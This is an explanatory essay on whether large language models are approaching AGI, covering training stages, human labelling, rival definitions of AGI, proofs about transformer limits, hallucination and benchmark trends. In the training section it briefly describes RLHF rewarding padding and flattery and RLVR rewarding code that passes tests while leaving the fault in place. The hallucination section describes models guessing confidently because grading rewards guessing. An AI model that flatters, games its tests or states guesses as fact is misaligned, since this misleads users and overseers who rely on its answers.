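# Are current large language models approaching AGI? The evidence from their capabilities and their reliance on human labelling

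## Language models, the human input to them, and the meanings of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial system about as capable as people across nearly the full range of cognitive tasks, unlike a chess program or pocket calculator, which outdoes people at only one. Researchers disagree about what matching people in this way requires. The usual candidates are large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which respond to written requests with text, computer code and, increasingly, actions on a computer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra had brought AGI or made it imminent, as Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Sceptics answer that the models still have gaps that test scores don't reveal, and that much of the models' skill comes from human work that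 companies pay for. The dispute is partly about facts about the models and partly about what AGI means.

### Tokens, transformers and weights

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens. A token may be a common word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. "Unhelpful", for instance, might become "un", "help" and "ful". Each token has a number in a fixed list. The model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next, given the tokens so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. In the simplest arrangement, a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds of calculation.

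Nearly all large language models use some form of the transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, with more coming from the most relevant tokens. For example, in "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", attention can add information from "trophy" to the list for "it".

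How much each token draws from the others depends on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that hold everything it has learned. Training changes the weights, but ordinary use does not. The model can still use facts that a user puts in the current conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. They reserve the term continual learning for lasting gains in knowledge or skill that a model makes from experience after training, without losing earlier abilities.

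### The stages of training

A new language model's weights start as random numbers, and its output is gibberish. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes a huge collection of text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists web crawls, books and articles as the usual sources. At each point the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the text itself supplies each next token. Predicting well requires grammar and a fair amount of knowledge, since the word after "the capital of Australia is" depends on geography. Pretraining produces a base model, which treats an instruction as text to complete, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers.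 Given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a base model may therefore produce more quiz questions instead of an answer.

Post-training is everything after pretraining that shapes what the model does with its knowledge. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the company pays people to write requests together with good answers, and trains the model to imitate the answers. The model still learns by next-token prediction, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, identifies SFT as the stage where the model changes from continuing a text to answering. The drawback of imitation is that somebody has to be able to write a good answer for the model to imitate.

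Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on the fact that judging answers is often easier than writing them. The model writes several answers to a request, and paid annotators mark which they prefer. From thousands of such comparisons, the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will favour. The original model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the original model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A variant that needs less computation, direct preference optimization, adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. Padding and flattery can earn a high score, a known weakness of RLHF that *What Broke & Why* attributes to the use of a model as the judge.

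Our company's last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program judges the model's work. The model attempts mathematical problems with known answers, or programming tasks with tests that the finished code must pass, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Models trained this way typically write a long intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses the term "reasoning models" for language models that have had reinforcement learning to produce such text automatically. The program is less likely than a reward model to reward an answer that merely sounds good, but it checks only what its author thought to check. If the tests for a software repair miss the fault, training can reward code that passes the tests but leaves the fault in place.

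Actual projects blend these stages. *FLOORA* (2026) trains a model to design building layouts. It first fine-tunes the model on layouts that architects had edited, then makes a reward model from a copy of the result. The final stage combines the reward model's score with rewards that a program can verify. The program's rewards have fixed limits and the reward model's score has none, so the score had to be rescaled, and *FLOORA* reports that the choice of scale could alter how much weight human preference carried.

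### Text and labelling

People contribute to each of these stages in different ways. Pretraining text is mostly material that people wrote for other purposes, such as encyclopedia articles, novels, forum replies and computer programs. Human labelling, by contrast, is paid work meant to produce a training signal, and it takes several forms.

Example answers for SFT are the most direct form of human input, but each piece of work supports the least training, since an answer shows the model how to handle only one kind of request. Ratings support more, because a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons can score millions of answers that no person reads. Similarly, a mathematician writes a problem and its solution once, and the model may then attempt it thousands of times without anyone checking its answers by hand. The word "verifiable" can therefore give a wrong impression of how much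 human work RLVR involves, because the checking is automatic but people often wrote the problem, the reference answer and the tests.

Much professional work has no answer that a program can check, so companies use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on rubrics written by experts. These rubrics divide the grade into many small criteria, so a partly correct response earns part of the reward, and the model can learn even from tasks it never fully completes. Labellers and engineers also build RL environments, where a model practises by trial and error. These are simulated workplaces or problems with a grader attached, such as a mock customer-service desk with invented clients and a database of orders.

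Whether human work counts as text or labelling depends on why someone did it. A textbook exercise in the pretraining data is text written for students, but the same exercise is labelling if a company commissioned it for RLVR. A model's skill at algebra may come from both, and nobody can tell from its answers alone how much each contributed. Models now also generate some of the training material, such as the synthetic prompts used for *FLOORA*, which makes the human contribution less direct without removing it.

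### Agents and harnesses

A model by itself only turns text, and in many cases images or sound, into output. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible. For example, when the model writes a request for a web search in an agreed format, the harness runs the search, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again. A harness can also save notes to a file and insert them into the model's input in a later session, so the system can retain information without any change to the model's weights.

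Developers decide how freely an agent acts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates this with a single agent whose designers vary how much the user must be involved while keeping its model, tools and environment the same. How independently a system operates is therefore a poor guide to its ability.

The harness also complicates measurement. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, because companies often do not disclose its parts and outsiders may be unable to separate them. They concede that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

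### Definitions of AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how new technologies might destabilise relations between military powers. He meant systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He was concerned with their ability to replace people in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle, and did not require them to be conscious.

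Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same phrase in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to Burnell, Legg and colleagues. He suggested it to Ben Goertzel as the title of a book, which was published in 2007. The book's definition of AGI included the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. Legg and Goertzel also proposed a simpler definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues note in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that this definition does not specify which tasks or which people.

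OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, matching people is not enough, and abilities that earn no wage do not count. Morris and colleagues object that some parts of intelligence have no clear price. They add that an economic test seems to require deployment, so a system kept out of work by law might fail it for reasons unrelated to ability. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) relays a press account of leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI used a cruder financial test, tying a declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. Such a threshold settles contractual rights, and it would be strange to read it as a measure of cognition. When Altman restated OpenAI's mission in *Our principles* in April 2026, he mentioned AGI but did not define it.

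Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme that separates performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, which is the range of tasks over which it does so. Other definitions combine the two. A calculator, for example, has superhuman performance but almost no generality. The performance levels are "Emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person), "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (the 90th), "Exceptional" (the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). To earn a rating as a general system, an AI must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical work is optional. Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI came closest to most earlier definitions, while OpenAI's threshold better fitted the Exceptional level. They rated the chatbots of September 2023,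 which have long since been superseded, as Emerging.

This scheme has only two grades of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five degrees, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality as sufficient. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could take on an open-ended range of tasks, and he told Musser that AGI arrived when machines gained command of language. Morris and colleagues reply that a system that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is general but not good enough.

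*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, requiring an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores an AI on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition, which psychologists derived from a century of test results. The abilities include reasoning, working memory, vision and the long-term storage of new memories, and each counts for a tenth of the score. Only a score of 100% amounts to AGI. The paper has 33 authors, including some prominent critics of the field. They say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, so a high score would not predict which jobs a system could take over.

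In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, how much practice it had and how far the test departs from that practice. Of two systems with the same prior knowledge and practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. He rejects skill alone as the measure because developers can "buy" almost any level of performance on a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. To measure how far the test departs from practice, he compares the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice with the shortest one that does well enough in the test. The measure is the amount of additional programming needed to turn the first into the second, as a share of the second program's length. If that share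 is zero, the practice solution already works in the test, so a good result shows no ability to adapt.

Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. He treats generality as a matter of degree even in people, who navigate well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. A dialogue published in reply, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

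### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a hypothetical system does nine-tenths of all paid work, measured by wages, better than the people who do it now, and without supervision. Its makers achieved this by buying millions of practice tasks for every occupation. Each job comes with a complete written file, which the system needs because it retains nothing from one job to the next. To learn a kind of task that nobody prepared it for, it needs thousands of examples, while a person would need three.

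This system is AGI by OpenAI's charter, and Agüera y Arcas would have accepted something far weaker. It is not AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues, because it scores nothing for storing long-term memories and so its total cannot pass 90%. Chollet would credit it with a great deal of skill but little intelligence. The verdict from Morris and colleagues is harder to predict. They ask for performance on "most" tasks, which it delivers, but they also call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality, and it is very weak at that. Gubrud's definition requires a system to be usable in "essentially any phase" of operations, which would probably exclude this one once a factory adopted an unfamiliar process. Legg and Goertzel's simpler formula asks for the tasks that people can typically do. Remembering last month's conversation is surely one of these, and the system cannot do it,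 but the formula does not specify how many such failures a system may have.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly tested the real claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the psychometric definition, the skill-acquisition definition and the one with separate levels of capability, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He chose and scored the definitions alone, so the exercise is more useful as a demonstration than as a measurement. He concludes that more evidence about capability cannot be relied on to end the dispute. That is right for uneven systems like the imagined one. But a system that learned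 quickly, remembered what it learned and did all paid work better than people would satisfy every definition above, so the choice between them would hardly matter.

Researchers who agree on the tasks may still compare a system with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the skill in question. Burnell and colleagues, from the same company, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A model could translate Portuguese better than half of that sample and still be worse at it than nearly every translator.

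### Three senses of "approaching"

The claim that language models are approaching AGI can be about how capable they are now, how fast they improve, or how companies build them.

The question of level is how near today's systems are to AGI. Answering it requires a definition of AGI, a group of people to compare the systems with, and a stated harness. An average score is a poor answer when abilities are as uneven as the imagined system's, because excellent results in nine areas can hide a zero in the tenth, and that zero may keep the system from working alone.

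Pace is the speed at which the gap between a system and AGI closes, and it is separate from the size of the gap. It also depends on how AGI is defined. Performance on paid tasks might double in a year while the number of examples needed to learn a new task stays the same, so a rising score on one measure is not enough to show progress on another.

The question of method is whether pretraining and post-training, roughly as they are done now, can close the gap between current models and AGI. Rapid progress is some evidence that they can, but progress may level off before AGI, and continued improvement does not show at what level that would happen. A large remaining gap does not prove that these methods cannot close it.

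Morris and colleagues argue that AGI should be defined by what a system can do, not how it does it, so reliance on human labelling doesn't affect their assessment of a model's current level. It does affect an assessment under Chollet's definition, which discounts skill gained through extensive training data. Under either definition, this reliance matters to how far the current method can progress. If each new skill requires new human examples, ratings or graded problems, progress will be limited by how many people can provide. If training on some tasks improves performance on others that nobody labelled, that limit matters much less.

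## What mathematical results say transformers can and cannot do

Computer scientists have proved several limits on what transformers can do, whatever their training. These proofs could help determine whether current methods can lead to AGI, but some apply only to a model that answers without writing out its steps, and others depend on contestable assumptions about what the model has to learn.

### One pass through the layers

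A transformer uses the same number of layers for a ten-word question as for a ten-thousand-word one. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, using the previous layer's results. A longer input therefore requires more calculation, but not more sequential steps.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0, as long as the number of digits in its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. TC0 is defined using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that compute an answer from a string of zeros and ones. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays the same as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the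 input's length. The gates may include threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a set number of their inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the usual method of proof, which replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. The circuit for attention needs threshold gates because attention averages many numbers, and the whole circuit has fixed depth because the transformer has a fixed number of layers.

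A shuffling game shows what this rules out. Put five cups in a row with a ball under the first, and read out a list of shuffles. "Swap positions 1 and 2", then "swap positions 2 and 3", takes the ball to position 3. In the opposite order the same two swaps take it to position 2, so the order matters. A computer can save time by merging neighbouring shuffles in pairs, which reduces 1,000 shuffles to one in 10 rounds and a million in 20. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, and the number of layers does not. Nobody has found a constant-depth circuit that handles lists of every length, and most specialists believe that none exists. (With four cups or fewer, there is one.)

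In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on the five-item version. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for randomly guessing a number from one to five.

The theorem limits transformers only if TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in a time bounded by some power of the input's length. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved this. The theorem also concerns exact answers to inputs of unlimited length. If two layers could do one round of merging, a 40-layer transformer could in principle handle a million shuffles, which is more than anyone is likely to ask about.

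### Writing out the steps

The theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output. When a model writes a chain of thought, each token becomes input for the next pass, so a result that took every layer to compute is available again at the first layer. In the shuffling game, the model can write down the arrangement after each shuffle, so it only has to apply one shuffle at a time. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can, by computing one gate per step.

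They also tested whether writing out the steps itself helped, since training on written steps gives a model more information than training on final answers alone. They trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. Only the models that could read back their steps did well on the shuffling task. The theory also fits an earlier finding that writing a row of dots before answering works no better than answering directly, since the dots take up passes through the model without carrying any results forward.

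How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little. If the number of steps is proportional to the length itself, a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of internal states, which is enough for the shuffling game. If the number of steps is bounded by some power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, a very large class that includes sorting, finding routes and solving systems of linear equations.

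These proofs use a simplified form of attention and a slightly altered design. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that a transformer with standard attention can simulate any computer program if its chain has unlimited length. "Polynomially many" steps can also be a very large number. For a 1,000-token input, the cube of the input's length is a billion steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running so many passes is probably infeasible. Even a chain of practical length helps only if the model makes few enough errors. Still, today's reasoning models use more than one pass to answer, so the limit on a single pass does not show that transformers cannot reason step by step.

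### Why base models state falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Their explanation applies to any model that learns the distribution of a body of text, whether or not it is a transformer. They compare writing a statement with the easier task of judging one. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half random falsehoods, and a classifier that has to sort them. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. If V is the number of valid statements, then

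generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training text. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

The inequality holds because both kinds of sorting mistake lead to errors when the model writes. If the classifier accepts a falsehood, the model produces that falsehood with probability above 1/E. If it rejects many valid statements, the model gives them too little probability, and a calibrated model then has to spread the missing probability over other statements below the threshold. Nearly all of those are false when falsehoods greatly outnumber truths, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364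 wrong ones.

Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that is missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this will happen with a method from Alan Turing, in which the share of items seen exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further birthday questions drawn in the same way would concern people whose birthdays are not in the text. A calibrated base model would answer these about as often as the rest and would nearly always be wrong. The theorem subtracts corrections of about 2 percentage points here, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 18%. With only 10,000 statements, the corrections would be about 90 points, and the theorem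 would not establish any minimum error rate.

An earlier version of the bound, by Kalai and Vempala, defined hallucination without regard to truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was a correct new discovery. The 2025 version separates valid statements from false ones.

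Rare facts are only one cause of errors. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it received the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model, counted them correctly by spelling the word out.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that used a list of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as a model of text, but post-training does not have to preserve that kind of calibration.

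"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations persist after post-training largely because of how researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of getting a date right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for abstaining. The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would then lose a point on average by answering, while one with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

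The arithmetic shows which behaviour earns the higher score, but not how much of a particular model's hallucination comes from its developer's pursuit of such scores. Measuring that would take an experiment in which only the grading changed. The argument has still had some influence, and *Nature* published a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

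### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a much stronger conclusion by a different argument. They list every model in some class, at every stage of its training, and number the questions it might face. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model listed is therefore wrong about at least one question, and a refinement of the argument makes each wrong about infinitely many.

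The proof is sound, but it defines "truth" specifically to contradict the models' answers, and nothing suggests that the facts of chemistry or history have this form. The argument also counts any failure to compute the right answer as hallucination. By that definition, a model hallucinates if it fails to list every string of a given length, even though the list becomes too long for any computer to produce as the length grows. A 2025 paper is titled *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Both claims can be true, because a model can fail on infinitely many questions that almost nobody asks.

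OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of Kalai and colleagues' paper for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They have established that no model can answer every possible question correctly, a result that applies once a model answers questions outside its training data, as any useful model must. A model could still make few false statements, though it may have to leave many questions unanswered.

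### Measured hallucination

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the firm Artificial Analysis, deducts points for wrong answers and has a scale from −100 to +100. When the firm introduced the test in 2025, a right answer earned a point, a wrong answer lost one and an abstention scored zero, so a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scored 0. Those rules match Kalai and colleagues' scheme with a confidence target of 50%.

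In October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led version 1.1 of the test with a score of 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). If the scoring has not changed, the model could have earned that score by answering 77% of the questions correctly and 23% wrongly, or by answering 54% correctly and none wrongly. Users would find these results very different, but they can't tell from the score alone which one occurred.

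OpenAI's GPT-5.5 result from April 2026 shows why it helps to report more than one figure. The website Live in the Future, a secondary source, put the model's accuracy at 57%, then the highest on the test, and its hallucination rate at nearly nine in ten. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly. Together, these figures would mean that GPT-5.5 got about 38% of all the questions wrong and scored about 20. It answered many questions correctly but seldom declined to answer the rest, and grading on accuracy alone rewards that behaviour. Gemini 4 Carbon's higher score suggests that developers can do better, although the two results may come from different versions of the test.

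### The argument that learning AGI is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij et al., 2024) makes the broadest mathematical argument against current methods. It argues that no practical method could produce human-like intelligence by learning from data, even under ideal conditions.

1. A distribution of pairs, each made up of a situation and a suitable behaviour, can represent how people behave.
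2. A developer can draw error-free samples from this distribution and may use any learning method.
3. To succeed, the developer only has to find a program of limited length that chooses suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance.
4. A fast method for finding such programs would also solve a certain decision problem. In that problem, one receives samples and a guarantee that either some short program reproduces the behaviour perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. To tell which is true, one could run the learning method and test the resulting program on fresh samples.
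5. The decision problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution to it would yield fast solutions to a huge family of problems, including many in scheduling and logic. Most computer scientists believe that no such solutions exist.

If all this is right, the time needed to learn human-like behaviour grows so fast with the size of the situations that no realistic amount of computing power would be enough.

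*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) finds a flaw in how van Rooij and colleagues' proof treats the distribution to be learned. Their abstract and informal introduction discuss situations and behaviours, but the proof in their appendix lets the distribution be anything a fast program can sample. In some of these distributions, the pattern is as hard to find as in a good cipher. Learning all of them would be impossible, but a developer's method only needs to learn human behaviour, which may be far more regular. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is among the hard cases.

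The low standard of success in step 3 makes the problem worse, because language models already predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, and they learned to do so from samples. If the theorem concerns situations of ever-increasing size, as a defender could argue, then success at present sizes does not refute it, but the theorem also doesn't predict failure at any particular size. *Barriers* does not claim to have proved that learning can produce AGI, and nobody else has proved it.

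### From worst cases to trained models

A proof of impossibility covers every possible setting of a model's weights, so more text, more labelling or better training cannot overcome the limit while the proof's conditions hold. But developers can often change those conditions. A model that cannot follow a million shuffles in one pass can write out the steps, or write a ten-line program for its harness to run. Xu and colleagues accept that their main theorem does not apply to a model that draws on outside knowledge.

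A proof that transformers can do a task shows that some setting of the weights would work, but training may never find it. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link between formal results and trained models a central challenge for their field. A worst-case proof shows that a model must fail on some input, but not how often it will fail. The rate could be one in a billion questions or one in two, so it has to be measured with tests, such as experiments on puzzles of growing size.

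These theorems also provide no comparison with people, which most definitions of AGI require. A person who hears 1,000 shuffles and must name the final arrangement at once will also have to guess, but will do much better with a pencil and time to write down each arrangement. Nobody has shown that people can solve NP-hard problems quickly or know a stranger's birthday without being told.

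## Benchmark scores and how fast they rise

Researchers measure how often trained models fail by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of grading the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. On several well-known benchmarks, the best score has risen from less than a tenth of the maximum to more than half within about two years. People who think language models are approaching AGI treat this rise as evidence. But a score covers only the tasks in the test, so their argument depends on how well those tasks represent tasks outside the test.

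### How researchers build a benchmark

The makers of a benchmark choose the tasks, what counts as a correct answer and the conditions under which a model works. FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, has unusually explicit rules. Mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, and the hardest ones make up Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model may run computer code and use up to a million tokens. It submits a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and an incorrect one earns none, however good the reasoning. Tier 4 now has 43 problems. Epoch has published two as examples and scores models on the other 41, so each of those is worth about 2.4 percentage points.

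*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a much broader test, with 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions in dozens of subjects. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it by collecting questions from experts around the world and rejecting every question that leading models answered correctly. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), and reviewers chose the final set from these. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. The score was bound to be low because the exam consisted of questions that models of the time had failed.

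SWE-bench tests software repair. The model receives the code of a real open-source project and a description of a fault, and has to change the code to fix it. A program then tests the result. The original benchmark had 2,294 tasks. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that programmers had screened for fairness.

### Records on three benchmarks

| Benchmark | Early record | Later record | What changed |
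|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3% (o1, January 2025) | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | The later score allows the model to use tools |
| SWE-bench | About 2% (Claude 2, October 2023) | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | The later score is for the 500 Verified tasks |

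OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the Tier 4 record, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. Corrections to the test cannot explain much of the rise. A score of 5% on the original 50 problems means two or three correct answers. Even if nobody could have earned a point on the 19 problems that Epoch later corrected or removed, those answers would be only about 8% of the other 31.

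Anthropic itself reported the 74.2% score on Humanity's Last Exam, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) repeats. Scores on this exam can vary considerably with tools and other settings. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, scored 55.5% in Artificial Analysis' own run, published in *Humanity's Last Exam*, and 63.8% with tools in OpenAI's table. Live Science puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields, but no one person is an expert in all of the exam's subjects.

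The SWE-bench row ends with the record as of February 2026, when OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, published seven months later, do not include the benchmark.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Tests that were hard in 2023 are too easy for today's models, and older models would score almost nothing on today's hardest tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts old and new models on one scale even if they have no test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

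expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. As C rises above D, the score climbs towards 100% along an S-shaped logistic curve.

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on the old test, which the formula converts into a capability 10 points above that test's difficulty. It scores 27% on the new test, which puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty, so the new test must be 20 points harder than the old one. Model B has taken only the new test and scored 73%, so its capability is 10 points above the new test's difficulty, 20 points above model A's capability and 30 points above the old test's difficulty. The formula therefore predicts that model B would score about 95% on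 the old test.

The real index does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A statistical program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with an uncertainty range for each. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes carry little information. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

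Epoch estimates that the best model's ECI has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. How much this raises the score on a particular benchmark depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch estimates a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. A year's progress at this rate could raise a score from 18% to 82% on ARC-AGI, but only from 36% to 64% on WeirdML. Scores can therefore jump suddenly on a benchmark with a steep slope even if overall progress has not sped up.

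The index becomes less precise as models reach the top of the available tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows this using a simplified version of the model, where a score of 50% on Tier 4 determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within 4 points. GPT-6 Astra's Tier 4 score is well into the range where the estimate is imprecise.

A steady rise in ECI does not mean that ability grows by equal amounts each year. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares ECI points to IQ points, because the spacing of both depends on the assumptions of a statistical model. The scale also has no natural place for human level. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles but score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single number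 cannot represent both patterns, so that analysis uses four scales. The ECI is a reasonable measure of how fast models improve on the kinds of tests researchers build, but extending its trend line will not give a date for AGI.

### From a test score to general ability

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, separate performance on a fixed set of tasks from generality, which they first define as a model's expected performance over all the tasks that might arise:

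generality of M = E[f(t)], with t drawn at random from the task environment.

The score f(t) measures how well model M does on task t, from 0 to 1. The average of f(t) over a benchmark is a good estimate of its average over all the tasks if the benchmark is something like a random sample of them. If it isn't, the benchmark average can mislead, as when an engineer builds a robot for handball and badminton and then finds that it cannot play polo.

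They add that the average is not enough, because two systems can have the same average while one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures on trivial tasks with 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on single attempts. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining wrong answers involved visual perception.

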